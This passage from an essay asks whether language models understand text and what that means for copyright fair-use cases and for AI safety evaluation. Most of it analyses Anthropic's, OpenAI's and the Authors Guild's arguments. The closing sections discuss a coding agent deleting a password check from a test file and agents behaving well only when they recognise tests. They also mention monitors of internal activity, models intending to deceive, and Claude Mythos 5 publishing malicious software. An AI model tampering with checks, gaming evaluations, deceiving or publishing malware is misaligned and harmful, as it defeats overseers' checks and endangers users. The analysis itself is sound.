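Still, some of the companies' statements described what training puts into a model, not only why the works were copied. Anthropic wrote that works were used for the "factual statistical relationships between words", this time without mentioning concepts. This is true if it means only that a model learns by adjusting numbers to fit patterns in text. That is compatible with everything the researchers found, because training on such patterns can produce a representation of Texas as well as a rule of grammar. But if the statement means that the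 model learns nothing about meaning or style, it is false. A model that had learned only which words tend to follow which would not have changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento when researchers replaced its features for Texas with those for California.

Anthropic's own comments are hard to reconcile with the claim that models learn nothing about style. Later in the same document, it argued that copyright has never broadly prohibited imitating an artist's style, and that letting anyone own a style would stifle creativity. It would have had little reason to argue this if its models could not imitate style. Anthropic also called the model's parameters "unprotectable facts", then acknowledged that a model can memorise parts of its training data. Parameters that encode a memorised passage hold more than unprotectable facts, so the general description needed an exception.

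The interests that matter to fair use are the company's, so OpenAI addresses the wrong party when it says that the model is not interested in expression. A developer that wants fluent and varied prose benefits when the model learns from authors' choices of words. The Authors Guild compares OpenAI's position to saying that a music plagiarist is interested in the notes and their order but not in the melody.

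That comparison shows what is wrong with OpenAI's wording, but a plagiarist also gives the melody to listeners, which a model doesn't have to do. The Authors Guild also quotes the computer scientist Christopher Callison-Burch, who told Congress that models learn ideas, opinions and some common-sense reasoning from their training text. The Guild concludes that models are learning from the works' expressive content. But copyright leaves ideas and opinions free for anyone to use, so the testimony supports Anthropic's argument at least as well as the Guild's. Showing that a model learns meaning doesn't settle whether it took expression, though both sides argue as if it did.

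The Copyright Alliance (2023) avoided this confusion. It quoted Anthropic's claim that its use was transformative and replied that, after the Supreme Court's Warhol decision, a transformative purpose does not by itself decide whether a use is fair. This objection does not depend on whether Claude represents the ideas in the books.

A company could tell both courts and scientists that it copied books to build a model that represents their subject matter and can imitate many styles, and that the model has memorised some passages, which the company tries to keep from users. A lawyer could defend this as non-expressive use, and a researcher could publish it. This description is less comfortable for the company than "statistical relationships between words", because a judge might then ask how valuable those styles are and how many passages the model has memorised. The companies' submissions were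 mostly selective rather than contradictory, but they mislead readers who take "statistics" to rule out meaning and style.

### If models understood everything, or nothing

If researchers proved that a language model understands every text it processes, in all four senses, its developer could no longer suggest in a fair use case that the model learned nothing about meaning. The developer could compare the model to a human reader with more confidence, but the comparison would help little, because understanding a book gives a student no right to copy it. The nature of the books and the amount copied would not change. Authors might find it easier to argue that the model could write competing novels, though they would still need evidence of lost sales.

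The finding about experience would give authors one new legal argument, that a model that enjoyed a novel was a new reader. A court that accepted Sag's theory could reject the argument, but it would have to explain why only humans count as readers, which no judge has had to do.

If machine processing counted as understanding, a safety evaluator would have much more to reconsider than a copyright court. Suppose a coding agent that fully understood a test file had deleted a password check from it. The evaluator could rule out ignorance of the check's purpose as the reason. She would still need to find out whether the agent wanted the check gone or merely accepted the loss, because agents with the same knowledge can have different aims. She would also give less weight to good behaviour in tests, because the agent would probably recognise them as tests. Clearer instructions would help little,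 so its developers would have to concentrate on its aims. They would also have to consider whether training or testing could make it suffer.

Suppose researchers proved that models understand nothing. They would have to show that a model summarises a new document correctly with no semantic representations, no reference to the world and no experience, and that the experiments suggesting otherwise had been misinterpreted. Models would still understand in the functional sense, because anyone can check that their summaries are correct.

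A finding that a model represented no ideas could damage its developer's case in court, even though developers might expect it to help. The model would have to produce its sentences in some other way, and an obvious possibility is that it stored an enormous amount of other people's wording, like Block's conversation machine. Authors would ask experts to search the weights for their books, and would cite the Munich court's ruling that memorised lyrics are copies. The developer could still argue, as strongly as it can today, that no user had received any of the stored text.

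If models represented no outcomes, a safety evaluator would have to withdraw any claim that one had intended to deceive someone, because it couldn't have chosen an action for the sake of an outcome. Monitors that translate a model's internal activity into English would lose their purpose. But the record of what models had done would stay the same, and Claude Mythos 5 would still have published malicious software in a public repository. The next incident would be harder to predict, because the evaluator could no longer use a model's aims to predict what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. She might reasonably give such a model less access to the internet than one whose aims she had identified.
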